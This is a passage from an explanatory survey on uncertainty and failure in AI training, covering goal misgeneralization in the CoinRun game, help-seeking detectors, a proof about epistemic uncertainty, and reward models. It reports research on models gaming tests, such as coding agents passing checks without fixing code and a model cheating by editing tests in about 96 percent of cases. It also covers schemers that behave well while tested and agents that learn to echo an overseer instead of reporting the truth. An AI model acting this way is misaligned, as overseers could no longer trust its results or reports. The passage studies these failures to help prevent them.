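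Graham and colleagues' result suggests that some of the randomness in earlier studies came from unclear questions, or from questions on which a model had no reason to prefer one answer. It doesn't prove that the newer models are consistent in general, because the study used questions on which a contradiction is hard to justify.

Newer models also repeat their mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models that can interpret images, running each three times on the same 300 images of tangled paths, where the answer was a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence between 42 and 74 percent of the time, depending on the model. The rate was about 47 percent for GPT-5.4 and about 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Independent guesses would seldom match, because there are so many possible sequences.

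*Fork-and-Flush* (2026), a study of AI agents that do research, proposes that outcomes vary most when a task is at the edge of an agent's ability, which might explain how these results fit together. If the task is much too easy, every run succeeds, and if it is much too hard, every run fails in the same way. This is consistent with the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, p(1 − p), which is largest when the probability of success, p, is one half. If the hypothesis is right, the randomness that developers measure depends heavily on which tasks they choose.

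### The luck of a training run

Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead asked one trained model the same questions repeatedly. Their method measures how much the answers a user gets will vary, but not how different the model would have been if its developers had trained it again.

Training involves chance too. A random seed, the number that sets the software's random choices, can determine the network's starting point and the order of its training data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning each model five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's score for harmful answers was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that difference came from randomness in the answers.

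Variation between seeds can hide the effect researchers are looking for. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two training rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds for each, and measured how far each model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 with the accuracy reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 with the faithfulness reward. The averages differ by about 0.06, while the three accuracy runs span 0.18. A researcher who trained only one model with each reward could have found either reward scoring higher, depending on the seeds.

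Such comparisons are rare, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

Suppose that half of all random seeds produce a model that always cheats on a certain task, and the other half produce a model that never does. Before training, the developers' uncertainty is aleatory because the outcome depends on chance, and if they trained twenty models with different seeds, they would see variance. Once they have trained a single model, its behavior on the task is fixed, and testing it a thousand times will show no variance. If they haven't tested it on that task, their uncertainty is now epistemic.

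The same reasoning applies to goal misgeneralization, which can depend partly on the network's random initial weights. If an agent in the video game CoinRun always runs past the coin to the end of the level, its error is consistent, even if chance during training helped cause it.

### An error needs a target

Bias also depends on what counts as the right answer. Multiple-choice tests and software checks define that answer. Nobody had defined one for the open-ended safety questions, so Hägele and colleagues could measure how much the answers varied but not their bias.

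A coding agent that reward hacks SWE-bench, passing every check without repairing the software, has zero error on the benchmark and therefore neither bias nor variance. Its error would be almost entirely bias if it were scored against what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this problem and divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was small in their tests, but they worry that it would dominate in more capable systems with badly specified objectives. Their argument for expecting random failures is therefore also a reason to work harder on reward hacking.

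Training can make a model cheat very consistently. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained models in a setting where they could cheat by changing either the problem or the test that checked the solution. One model, which had seen demonstrations of cheating before reinforcement learning, came to cheat in up to about 96 percent of cases, and its cheating always involved changing the test. If that rate held for every problem and only honest solutions counted as correct, 96 percent of the model's squared error would be bias squared.

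RobertM complained that the paper assumes that models don't scheme, meaning hide a goal of their own. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a deceptive schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it consistently achieves an outcome that its developers don't want. That seems right once the schemer acts on its hidden goal. During testing, though, a successful schemer gives the answers its developers hope for, and those answers add nothing to bias or variance.

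### What a failure rate can describe

A rate of chance error can describe failures that come and go when the same model faces the same situation. For example, a model may usually solve a problem but sometimes drop a minus sign, or it may switch between two readings of a vague request. Developers can classify these failures, including intermittent harmful answers, as aleatory in advance, measure how often they occur by repeating the prompt, and reduce them with retries or averaging. But chance doesn't explain the rate itself. If fine-tuning raises a model's share of harmful answers from 1 percent to 20 percent, the training caused the increase, even if chance determines which answers are harmful.

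A single overall failure rate also does not distinguish slips from consistent failures. The erratic and steady agents both failed 40 percent of the time. Developers can tell such agents apart by repeating each task and recording the results for each task separately, but only for tasks they thought to include.

A model that consistently pursues a wrong goal fails like the steady agent. Its overall failure rate depends on how often testers include situations where that goal causes harm. The sphere-visiting agent's goal caused harm when its partner took a wrong route, so more runs with the expert would only have measured the agent's slips.

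## The game agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while jumping over gaps and dodging monsters. Software generates a new level each time, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. The game belongs to Procgen, a set that researchers built to study how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen before. In the standard version, however, the coin is always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

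Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this game for one of the first experimental demonstrations of the failure. They trained an agent on standard levels until it reliably reached the coin, giving it 10 points for doing so and nothing for anything else. Then they tested it on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still crossed the gaps and avoided the monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

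People had discussed the possibility online since at least 2016. Langosco and colleagues first called it "objective robustness failure", then took the name "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues, who reproduced the CoinRun result. Most later work on the subject builds on these two papers.

### Right, the wall or the coin

An agent that runs to the end of a level might be heading for the end wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues put in an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

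The researchers' training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. They showed the critic 950 images from the game. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just left of it. So the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, both without learning about the coin.

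A randomly placed coin sometimes lies in the agent's path, so the agent collects some coins by accident. Shah and colleagues checked for this by making the coin invisible, and their agent's average score hardly changed. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some effect in their version.

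They also proposed a formal test for this kind of failure. It compares how likely the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing a goal, averaged over all the goals it might have, with how likely the path would be if the agent were following a fixed routine, averaged over possible routines. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent earns little reward and the goal explanation makes its path more likely. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed. It gave a probability of 0.07 for a path that got stuck after the researchers moved the starting point. The test needs a path from the new situation, so it can classify a failure but not predict one. It also becomes impractical to compute in large environments.

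### A few moved coins

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Moving the coin in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far they moved the coin. When they scattered the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

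Other tasks needed more variety in training. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

This looks like epistemic uncertainty, because the training levels fitted two goals equally well and a small amount of the right data was enough to decide between them. For the category to help with prediction, though, some measure of that uncertainty should have been high before anyone moved the coin. The usual measure is disagreement within an ensemble, but Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across random seeds, so an ensemble of their agents would probably have agreed on running right.

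### Asking for help one move at a time

Even if training reveals no problem, an agent might become unsure when it finds a coin in an unfamiliar place, and it could then ask for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on standard levels and a second, the expert, on levels with moved coins. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next move.

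Five of their detectors used the agent's probabilities for its possible moves. One asked for help when the probability of the likeliest move fell below a threshold, and another when the probability of the move the agent had actually picked was low. Two more did the same with logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The fifth used entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

which is zero when one move has all the probability and largest when all moves are equally likely. The researchers set the thresholds from standard levels. If the top probability had been below 0.6 on 20 percent of time steps there, for example, a threshold of 0.6 would make the agent ask about a fifth of the time.

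A sixth detector, Deep SVDD, measured how unusual each scene was, without using the agent's moves. It trains a network to map familiar scenes into the smallest possible sphere, then scores a new scene by its distance from the centre. Trinh and colleagues tried it on the game's raw images and on the agent's internal representation of them.

The agent collected more coins with each of these methods than it did alone, which isn't surprising, because each gave it some help from an expert. The fairer comparison is with an agent that asks for help just as often but at random moments. The five methods based on moves did clearly worse than random asking, and Deep SVDD did about as well. Trinh and colleagues watched the runs and saw that the agent using its move probabilities rarely asked for help near the coin. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin.

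To see how much better a detector could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more on the levels with moved coins, which a real developer couldn't do. Both far outperformed every other method. The one that received the raw image asked for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. It seemed to have learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. If so, no detector that relies on that representation can respond to a coin in the wrong place.

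### When asking late is good enough

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports an experiment by Czempin and colleagues (2026), who changed the rules so that the expert, once asked, kept control for the rest of the level. They compared each detector with an agent that decides at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over. Neither an ensemble nor Deep SVDD did better than this random agent. The two best methods were very simple. One was the threshold on the probability of the most likely move, and the other was a timing rule that ignores the game and asks for help with the same small probability at every time step.

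The timing rule works because failures in CoinRun take a long time. If the agent asks with probability q at each step, the chance that it has asked within t steps is

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ.

Suppose q is 0.005. If the agent happens to hit the coin after 60 steps, the level ends, and the chance that it asked for help is only 26 percent. If it misses the coin and is still at the wall at step 600, the chance is 95 percent. Most requests therefore come after the agent has missed the coin, when the expert can still walk back and collect it.

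Plaut points out that this depends on the wrong goal being harmless. The agent loses only time by reaching the wall. If touching the wall killed the agent, and it usually got there in about 60 steps, an agent using the same rule would call the expert in time on only about a quarter of levels, and no more often on levels where the coin had moved. The confidence threshold may have the same weakness. It did worse than asking at random when help lasted one move and better when the expert took over completely, as one would expect if the agent still asks mainly at the wall.

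Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) also found no reliable detector in a broader comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. They tested 23 methods of deciding when an agent should hand over control to an expert, in 19 environments that included other Procgen games. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of what was possible. To choose among methods before the test, they simulated it on training levels, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as its expert. Even this simulation required a rough idea of how badly the real agent would do in the new situation. They argue that prediction would be impossible without any such knowledge.

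### Detecting an unfamiliar obstacle

Ensembles have done much better elsewhere. In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) trained several agents to cross a ten-by-ten grid with obstacles, then added an obstacle of a kind the agents had never seen. They counted how many agents chose each direction and took the variance of the counts, with low variance indicating uncertainty. If eight agents all choose "up", the counts are 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the variance is 12. If two agents choose each direction, the variance is zero.

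Agents can also disagree when they all choose good actions. If the goal is diagonally up and to the right, "up" and "right" are equally good, so the ensemble looks uncertain. The researchers corrected for this by replacing the new obstacle with a familiar one, measuring the variance again and using only the difference between the two measurements.

Without a detector, the average chance of hitting the new obstacle was about 42 in 1,000. Assuming the agent takes another route whenever the alarm sounds, the plain ensemble reduced this to 3.9 in 1,000 and the corrected version to 2.5. Both gave false alarms about 11 percent of the time. This is a success for ensemble disagreement, though in a very small environment.

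Eilers and colleagues conclude that their method can indicate ontological uncertainty, a term for which they cite Gansch and Adee. The term fits the agents in the sense that nothing in their training resembled the new obstacle. It fits the people running the system less well, because the correction works only if someone knows which object is unfamiliar and has a familiar one to replace it with.

Their result doesn't conflict with the one from CoinRun, because the two situations differ in what is new. Training had never shaped the agents' responses to the strange obstacle, so those responses varied. A CoinRun level with a moved coin contains only familiar things, and "go right" applies there as well as before. Plaut suggests that moving a small yellow object is a much subtler change than those researchers usually design such detectors to catch.

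### Levels that tell the goals apart

Changing the training has worked better than detecting the problem afterwards. The simplest change is to move some coins by hand, but developers have to know that the coin's position matters. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the search for the levels that matter.

Ordinary training optimizes for the average score. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for finding the cheese, and the cheese lies away from the corner in 1 percent of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner still averages about 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may well stop with this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent with the wrong goal can pass as nearly optimal when the share of levels that distinguish the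 two goals is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

The researchers replace the average with regret, which is the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. A second program, called the adversary, searches for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 on any level with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels, however rare they are. They prove that if training brings the worst regret down to nearly zero, the agent will do nearly as well as possible on any mix of the available levels.

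In experiments with three maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels distinguished the two goals, or about 1 percent in the easiest game. In CoinRun, 2 percent was enough, but that was the smallest nonzero share Langosco and colleagues tried. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1 percent. The strongest method worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level, which developers usually can't do. In a game where a mouse collects keys to open chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it used estimates of those scores.

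The proof assumes that the agent can train on levels that distinguish the two goals, and that the reward is correct on those levels. Someone must therefore have built a level generator that can put the cheese in different places, although nobody needs to have foreseen that the corner would become a rival goal. When none of the original levels distinguished the goals, the method could still succeed if the adversary could edit levels to move the cheese.

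A different remedy uses new levels without any reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent on standard levels, then let it explore 50 levels with moved coins and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) compared these recordings with the training data and produced two guesses about what earned the reward. One matched reaching the right-hand end, and the other getting the coin. A person looked at a picture illustrating each guess and picked the coin. The agent then trained on the new levels with that guess as its reward.

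| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, with jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both guesses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the guess | 71.70% |

Standard training improved on blindly moving right by less than four points, and Armstrong and colleagues think the gain came from avoiding monsters and getting stuck less often. ACE added about 16 points with one human choice and 10 without any, but even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, and several of the researchers worked for the company that owns it, so outsiders can't easily check how it makes its guesses.

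ACE produces useful disagreement by searching for different explanations of the same rewards, whereas an ordinary ensemble relies on its members happening to differ. But ACE still needs levels in which the two explanations predict different rewards, so developers need some examples of the new situation before the agent has to act in it.

### Whose mistake it was

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares objects to the term "misgeneralization". He describes two AIs that both seem to make people happy during training. One pursues a distorted idea of happiness and ends up drugging everyone. The other never pursued happiness, but had a mixture of goals that happened to produce kind behaviour until circumstances changed. Soares thinks the term is misleading in both cases and fits the second especially badly. Similarly, evolution selected primates for passing on their genes, and some of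 them later invented condoms. Those primates had never been pursuing genetic fitness, so they weren't stretching a concept of it too far.

Commenters on the post replied that "mis" expresses the programmer's judgement, as in saying that a program did the wrong thing. One used CoinRun to defend the term, arguing that "get the coin" described the agent's behaviour well during training but not afterwards, so it was the description that failed to generalize. That seems a fair defence of the word, and it fits the way Shah and colleagues define a goal. But accepting it also means accepting Soares's main point, that the system itself need not have got anything wrong by its own standards.

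An agent that has learned to go right faces no dilemma when it passes a coin, because it can keep moving right. Measuring its uncertainty from its move probabilities can therefore reveal doubt about how to cross a gap, but not about whether crossing it is worthwhile. This is consistent with the agent's tendency to ask for help at the wall, where moving right had stopped working. As with the sphere-visiting agent, the uncertainty that mattered was the developers' rather than the agent's.

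Plaut would respond by building agents that are uncertain about their objective. For example, a robot that has learned to make coffee on a clear worktop might find a vase in its way. Its training doesn't settle whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so it should ask. Plaut accepts that an agent with a wrong goal might avoid asking, and intends the method to be used during training, before such a goal has formed. The CoinRun agents weren't trained this way, so their results don't count against the proposal, but they do show that agents don't become uncertain about their objective by default.

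### The three questions applied to CoinRun

As with the agent that kept collecting shields, the category depends on what the developers had considered. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin on purpose, so the gap was epistemic for them, but it was ontological for anyone who never thought about the coin's position. Because the levels varied so much in other ways, a developer could easily have assumed they varied enough.

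The measurements usually associated with epistemic uncertainty would not have given a useful warning. Ensemble disagreement and Deep SVDD did no better than chance, and the confidence threshold helped mainly, it seems, because a late request was good enough. All three also needed a level with a moved coin. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead examines whether developers can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from how they trained it, using agents from more than 100 training procedures and over 250 test environments for each.

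The recommended remedy, more observations of the right kind, worked, and surprisingly few were needed, though varied training may also favour agents that seek reward for its own sake. With regret-based training, developers no longer have to guess which wrong goal the agent will learn. They still have to make sure that the feature distinguishing the intended goal from the wrong one can vary, which in CoinRun is the coin's position.

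## A proof that more training data can leave uncertainty untouched

A million more standard levels would have taught the CoinRun agent nothing about the coin, because the coin would have been next to the wall in every one. This is hard to reconcile with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty in machine learning. In a widely cited paper, Kendall and Gal (2017) define it as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition contradicts the formula researchers normally use to measure epistemic uncertainty.

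### A hidden bit

The proof uses a small example. Someone flips a fair coin and hides the result, J, which is either 0 or 1. Inputs come from two regions, and each input has an answer of 0 or 1. In region 0, each answer is a new flip of another fair coin and doesn't depend on J. In region 1, each answer equals J. A program trained only on examples from region 0 has to predict an answer in region 1.

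The training examples look the same whether J is 0 or 1, so a program that has seen a million of them can still only give even odds. With two equally likely answers, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.693. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms, and 0.693 nats make one bit.)

The standard formula splits this total into two parts:

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D),

where Y is the answer and D is the training data. The first term on the right is the aleatory part, the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew J. The second is the epistemic part, the amount by which learning J would reduce the uncertainty on average. In region 1, anyone who knows J knows the answer, so the aleatory part is zero and the epistemic part is the full log 2. It stays at log 2 for any amount of training data, but a single example from region 1 reveals J and brings it to zero.

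However, this uncertainty can't be epistemic by Kendall and Gal's definition, because no amount of training data explains it away. If there are only two categories, it must be aleatory, but the formula puts the aleatory part at zero. The formula and the definition are therefore inconsistent with each other.

Young concludes that an uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a source of data, which gives three categories instead of two:

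- Aleatory uncertainty remains even for someone who knows J.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data from the same source.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty doesn't go away with more data from the same source, but does with data from a different one.

A noisier version of the example contains two of these kinds of uncertainty at once. Suppose answers in region 1 match J only 90 percent of the time. Someone who knows J still faces 0.325 nats of aleatory uncertainty, and the other 0.368 nats are mechanism-reducible. One example from region 1 no longer determines J, but ten nearly do. Young proves that after k of them the epistemic part is at most 0.6ᵏ, or about 0.006 for ten. To add sample-reducible uncertainty, we could replace the fair coin in region 0 with one of unknown bias and ask the program to predict that too. More examples from region 0 would then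 reduce the uncertainty we added.

The distinction between the two kinds of epistemic uncertainty matters because developers should respond to one by collecting more data and to the other by collecting different data. A single figure for epistemic uncertainty doesn't show which they need.

### When informative examples are rare

Few real training sets contain no informative examples at all. Suppose a share η of the examples comes from region 1. In the version without noise, the program remains ignorant of J only if all n of its examples missed that region, so the average epistemic uncertainty is

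(1 − η)ⁿ log 2.

If η is one in 1,000, 90 percent of the uncertainty remains after 100 examples, 37 percent after 1,000 and less than 1 percent after 5,000. Most of the improvement comes once n is around 1/η, because by then the program will have seen about one informative example on average. Young proves a similar result for the noisy version. If η is one in 1,000 and answers match J 90 percent of the time, at least a quarter of the 0.368 nats remains for any training set of up to about 780 examples.

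Strictly speaking, Kendall and Gal's definition fails only when η is exactly zero. For any larger share, unlimited data would eventually reveal J. But developers have limited data, and if only one example in a million is informative, a developer with 10,000 examples will probably see none.

Even 1/η is optimistic for trained agents, because it describes an ideal learner that always draws the right conclusion from what it sees. In the harder maze games, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10 percent of levels distinguished it from the right one. In a run of 100,000 levels, that would be about 10,000 informative levels, whereas an ideal learner needs only one.

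More data can also increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two fair coins, A and B, are hidden, and the task is to predict B. Knowing A wouldn't help, so all the uncertainty about B is aleatory. A sensor then shows whether the coins match. B is still equally likely to be heads or tails, but now anyone who knew A would know B, so the uncertainty has become epistemic. In a less artificial experiment, Young considered two kinds of random curve that behave identically within the training range but differ outside it. As the number of training points rose from 2 to 32, the epistemic uncertainty at a point just outside the range rose by about a quarter, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats.

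An epistemic part that doesn't fall as data accumulates is therefore a possible warning sign. If the training data can't distinguish the possibilities, the epistemic part can't fall, so a clear fall shows that the data is informative. Young's test of this was right in all 20 trials on two artificial problems. However, the test can't show that data is uninformative, because an estimate that stays flat might be falling too slowly to notice. It also needs an accurate value for the epistemic part, which Young could calculate because the full list of possibilities was known. A game developer who had already listed "the agent wants the wall" as a possibility wouldn't need the test, because they could move the coin to tell the possibilities apart.

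### What "reducible" was supposed to mean

One objection is that nobody takes the definition so literally. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), for example, describes epistemic uncertainty as reducible in principle by additional information, but guarantees this only for unlimited data that covers the whole range of inputs. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also counts better models and better theory as ways to reduce it. On either reading, the hidden bit is ordinary epistemic uncertainty and the contradiction disappears.

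Young replies that this defence means abandoning the original definition. If "reducible" means reducible by some data, we have to say which data, which leads to the three-way split. Researchers also still use the literal version. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for adjusting both kinds of uncertainty estimate, expects epistemic uncertainty to shrink as the training data grows. More importantly, Young argues, researchers have built the literal version into their tools. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from the usual source. Researchers often validate a new estimator by showing that its estimates fall as the dataset grows, and at least one popular estimator has that fall built into its formula.

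The defence seems right about what most researchers would say, but it doesn't much help a developer whose software responds to uncertainty about the coin by generating another thousand standard levels.

Young doesn't claim the underlying idea is new. Bickford-Smith and colleagues had already defined reducible uncertainty as the expected fall in uncertainty after new data arrives. Calculating that fall requires specifying how the data will be gathered. They treat the usual epistemic formula as an estimate of the fall, and often a poor one, because it relies on the model's predictions of what the new data will look like. But an inaccurate estimate can still be useful for choosing data. When they used the formula to choose which examples to label next, the resulting models did better than those trained on examples chosen by total uncertainty.

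Other critics doubt that the two categories have settled meanings. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two, one in which the answer is always 0 and one in which it is always 1. Young's program is in the same position. Two definitions of epistemic uncertainty, both with serious supporters, give opposite results here. The uncertainty is as high as it can be if it means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means the number of possibilities left.

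Kirchhof and colleagues also discuss a chatbot that has received an unclear question. The same uncertainty is aleatory if the chatbot must answer immediately and epistemic if it can ask a follow-up question. Their strongest evidence against the distinction is a comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods that estimate both kinds of uncertainty. In every method, the two estimates ranked inputs in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep both terms for rough communication but ask researchers to say what causes an uncertainty and what they want to do about it.

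According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), Sale and colleagues hold the opposing view that these criticisms apply to particular formulas and not to the distinction itself. On this view, once a researcher has stated what may change, such as the amount of data, the features or the type of model, the uncertainty is either reducible or it isn't. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* largely agrees, but asks researchers to specify what may change in every case. In one of its experiments, a model limited to straight boundaries had to separate two classes divided by a curve. It stayed too uncertain however much data it received, so a researcher using the two-way split would have attributed the uncertainty to noise. A larger network removed the extra uncertainty.

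There is less disagreement here than the titles suggest. Nearly everyone involved accepts that calling uncertainty "reducible" is incomplete without saying what would reduce it. For goal misgeneralization, reducing it usually requires a new kind of situation.

### Eight networks that agree on fifty-fifty

Young also tested whether ensemble disagreement would detect the hidden bit. The experiment used the noisy version, in which the true epistemic part is 0.368 nats. Eight small networks trained on a stream of tasks, each with a new hidden bit. In each task, a network saw 12 coin flips that revealed nothing about the bit, predicted an answer in region 1 and received a score.

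After ten training steps, the networks' disagreement was 0.231 nats. After 30,000 steps it was 0.00035, although the true value hadn't changed.

The networks stopped disagreeing because they had all learned to make the best possible prediction, which was always 50 percent. This was the best prediction because the hidden bit was 1 in half of the tasks and the scoring rule heavily penalised confident mistakes. The networks' early disagreement came from their random starting weights and had nothing to do with the bit.

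The standard measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In an ensemble that represented the uncertainty properly, half the members would predict 10 percent and half would predict 90 percent. The average prediction would be 50 percent, with an entropy of 0.693, and each member's entropy would be 0.325, so the disagreement would be 0.368, which is the correct value. In the trained ensemble, both entropies are about 0.693, so the disagreement is nearly zero. The total uncertainty is still correct, but almost all of it is classified as chance. A developer who relied on this result would conclude that more data of any kind was pointless, even though a few examples from region 1 would have removed more than half of the uncertainty. Checking the predictions against outcomes wouldn't expose the problem, because answers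 given a probability of 50 percent do occur half the time.

These networks practised on many tasks and received scores for answers in region 1, whereas a game agent usually trains on one set of levels and never trains on the other kind. Young's second result is closer to the game agent's situation. It concerns linear models with more adjustable weights than training examples, so many settings fit the data perfectly. Training changes the weights only as far as the data requires, and anything the data doesn't determine keeps its random starting value. The variance of predictions across an ensemble of these models is therefore proportional to the variance of the starting weights. Doubling the spread of the starting weights quadruples the variance of the predictions, even with the same training data. Experiments with ensembles of 256 models matched this formula with a median error of 1.9 percent.

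So training can make disagreement far too low or leave it at whatever level the starting weights produce. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, identify another limit. Disagreement in an ensemble measures conflict among the hypotheses it contains, but not ignorance of the ones it lacks. They trained five networks to recognise ten kinds of object and then mixed photographs of house numbers into the test. The networks did not systematically disagree more about the house numbers than about pictures of the ten kinds of object.

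Aldomà and colleagues would add a separate measure of how ordinary an input is. That would solve Young's example, since no training input came from region 1. It is less promising for CoinRun, where Deep SVDD, a similar measure, did no better than asking for help at random.

### The coin by the wall

CoinRun looks like a real case of the two-region example. Standard levels are region 0, levels with a moved coin are region 1, and the hidden bit is whether the reward comes from the coin or the wall. Both possibilities predict the same rewards on every standard level, so more of those levels can't distinguish them, but a single rewarded level with a moved coin can.

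This explains why more standard levels wouldn't have helped, but it doesn't describe what the agent did. An ideal predictor that had seen only standard levels would hedge between the coin and the wall. An agent that hedged might have hesitated near a moved coin, and a detector based on its move probabilities could have picked that up. The real agent ran past the coin. Young's networks agreed with one another because they had all learned to hedge, so each at least outputs even odds. The CoinRun agents agreed because they had all settled on going right, which is harder to notice.

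The proof doesn't explain why the agents learned to go right, which depends on the built-in tendencies of the network and the training method. The theorem about linear models doesn't identify those tendencies either. In that theorem, ensemble members differ because of their random starting weights, but in CoinRun, agents trained with different random seeds learned the same behaviour.

The example fits the developers better than it fits the agent, if the hidden bit stands for the goal the agent had learned. Tests on standard levels give the same results whichever goal the agent had learned, but a few tests with moved coins would show which one it was. On this reading, the developers' uncertainty was mechanism-reducible, and it doesn't matter whether the agent hedges.

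However, the calculation starts with a list of J's possible values and their probabilities. A developer who never thought of the wrong goal has no such list, so log 2 doesn't measure that developer's ontological uncertainty.

### Two goals with the same best behaviour

A second theorem from June 2026 deals with goals directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines goal-environment ambiguity as two goals having exactly the same best policies (rules for choosing actions) in every training situation. Standard CoinRun comes close to this, because the best route to the coin is also the best route to the end of the level.

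They then prove that training may produce an agent with the wrong goal if two conditions hold: training might produce any agent that behaves optimally in the training situations, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a very different one. The proof uses an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly everywhere. In training, its behaviour is also perfect by the standard of the intended goal, so the reward gives no reason to reject it. In some new situation the two goals require different behaviour, and there the agent does very badly by the intended standard while remaining just as competent.

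The theorem shows that good behaviour in training isn't enough evidence on its own that an agent has the right goal, but it doesn't give the probability of a wrong one. It assumes that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of the agents that do equally well on the training data. Real training methods have biases, and a developer who understood them might be able to predict which goal the agent would learn.

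The theorem also requires the two goals to match exactly. If one training level in a million had a moved coin, an agent that ignored the coin would no longer be optimal, and the theorem would not apply. The danger would remain, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent that fails so rarely can still count as nearly optimal.

Friedl and colleagues focus mainly on honesty. In one of their examples, developers train an agent to say whether code is correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes during training. The agent may learn to report whether the code is correct or what the engineer would think. Both goals produce the same correct answers until the agent meets code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. More examples of code that the engineer can judge correctly won't distinguish the two goals, just as more examples from region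 0 won't reveal J.

Including code with subtle bugs could separate them, but the engineer can't label that code correctly. This makes the problem harder than CoinRun, where anyone could move the coin and still know which outcome to reward. The theorem covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of the network.

Labelling the harder code anyway could make things worse. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that if the engineer makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent with the highest possible reward will give the engineer's answer instead of its own best guess. In that case the failure is reward hacking, and more labels from the same engineer would only reinforce it.

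## Reward models that share the same mistakes

The engineer in Friedl and colleagues' example checked the agent's answers in person. A language model produces far more answers during training than people can check, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human judgements and use its scores as the proxy reward.

People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices. The usual formula is

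P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A leads by one point, people should choose it about 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95 percent.

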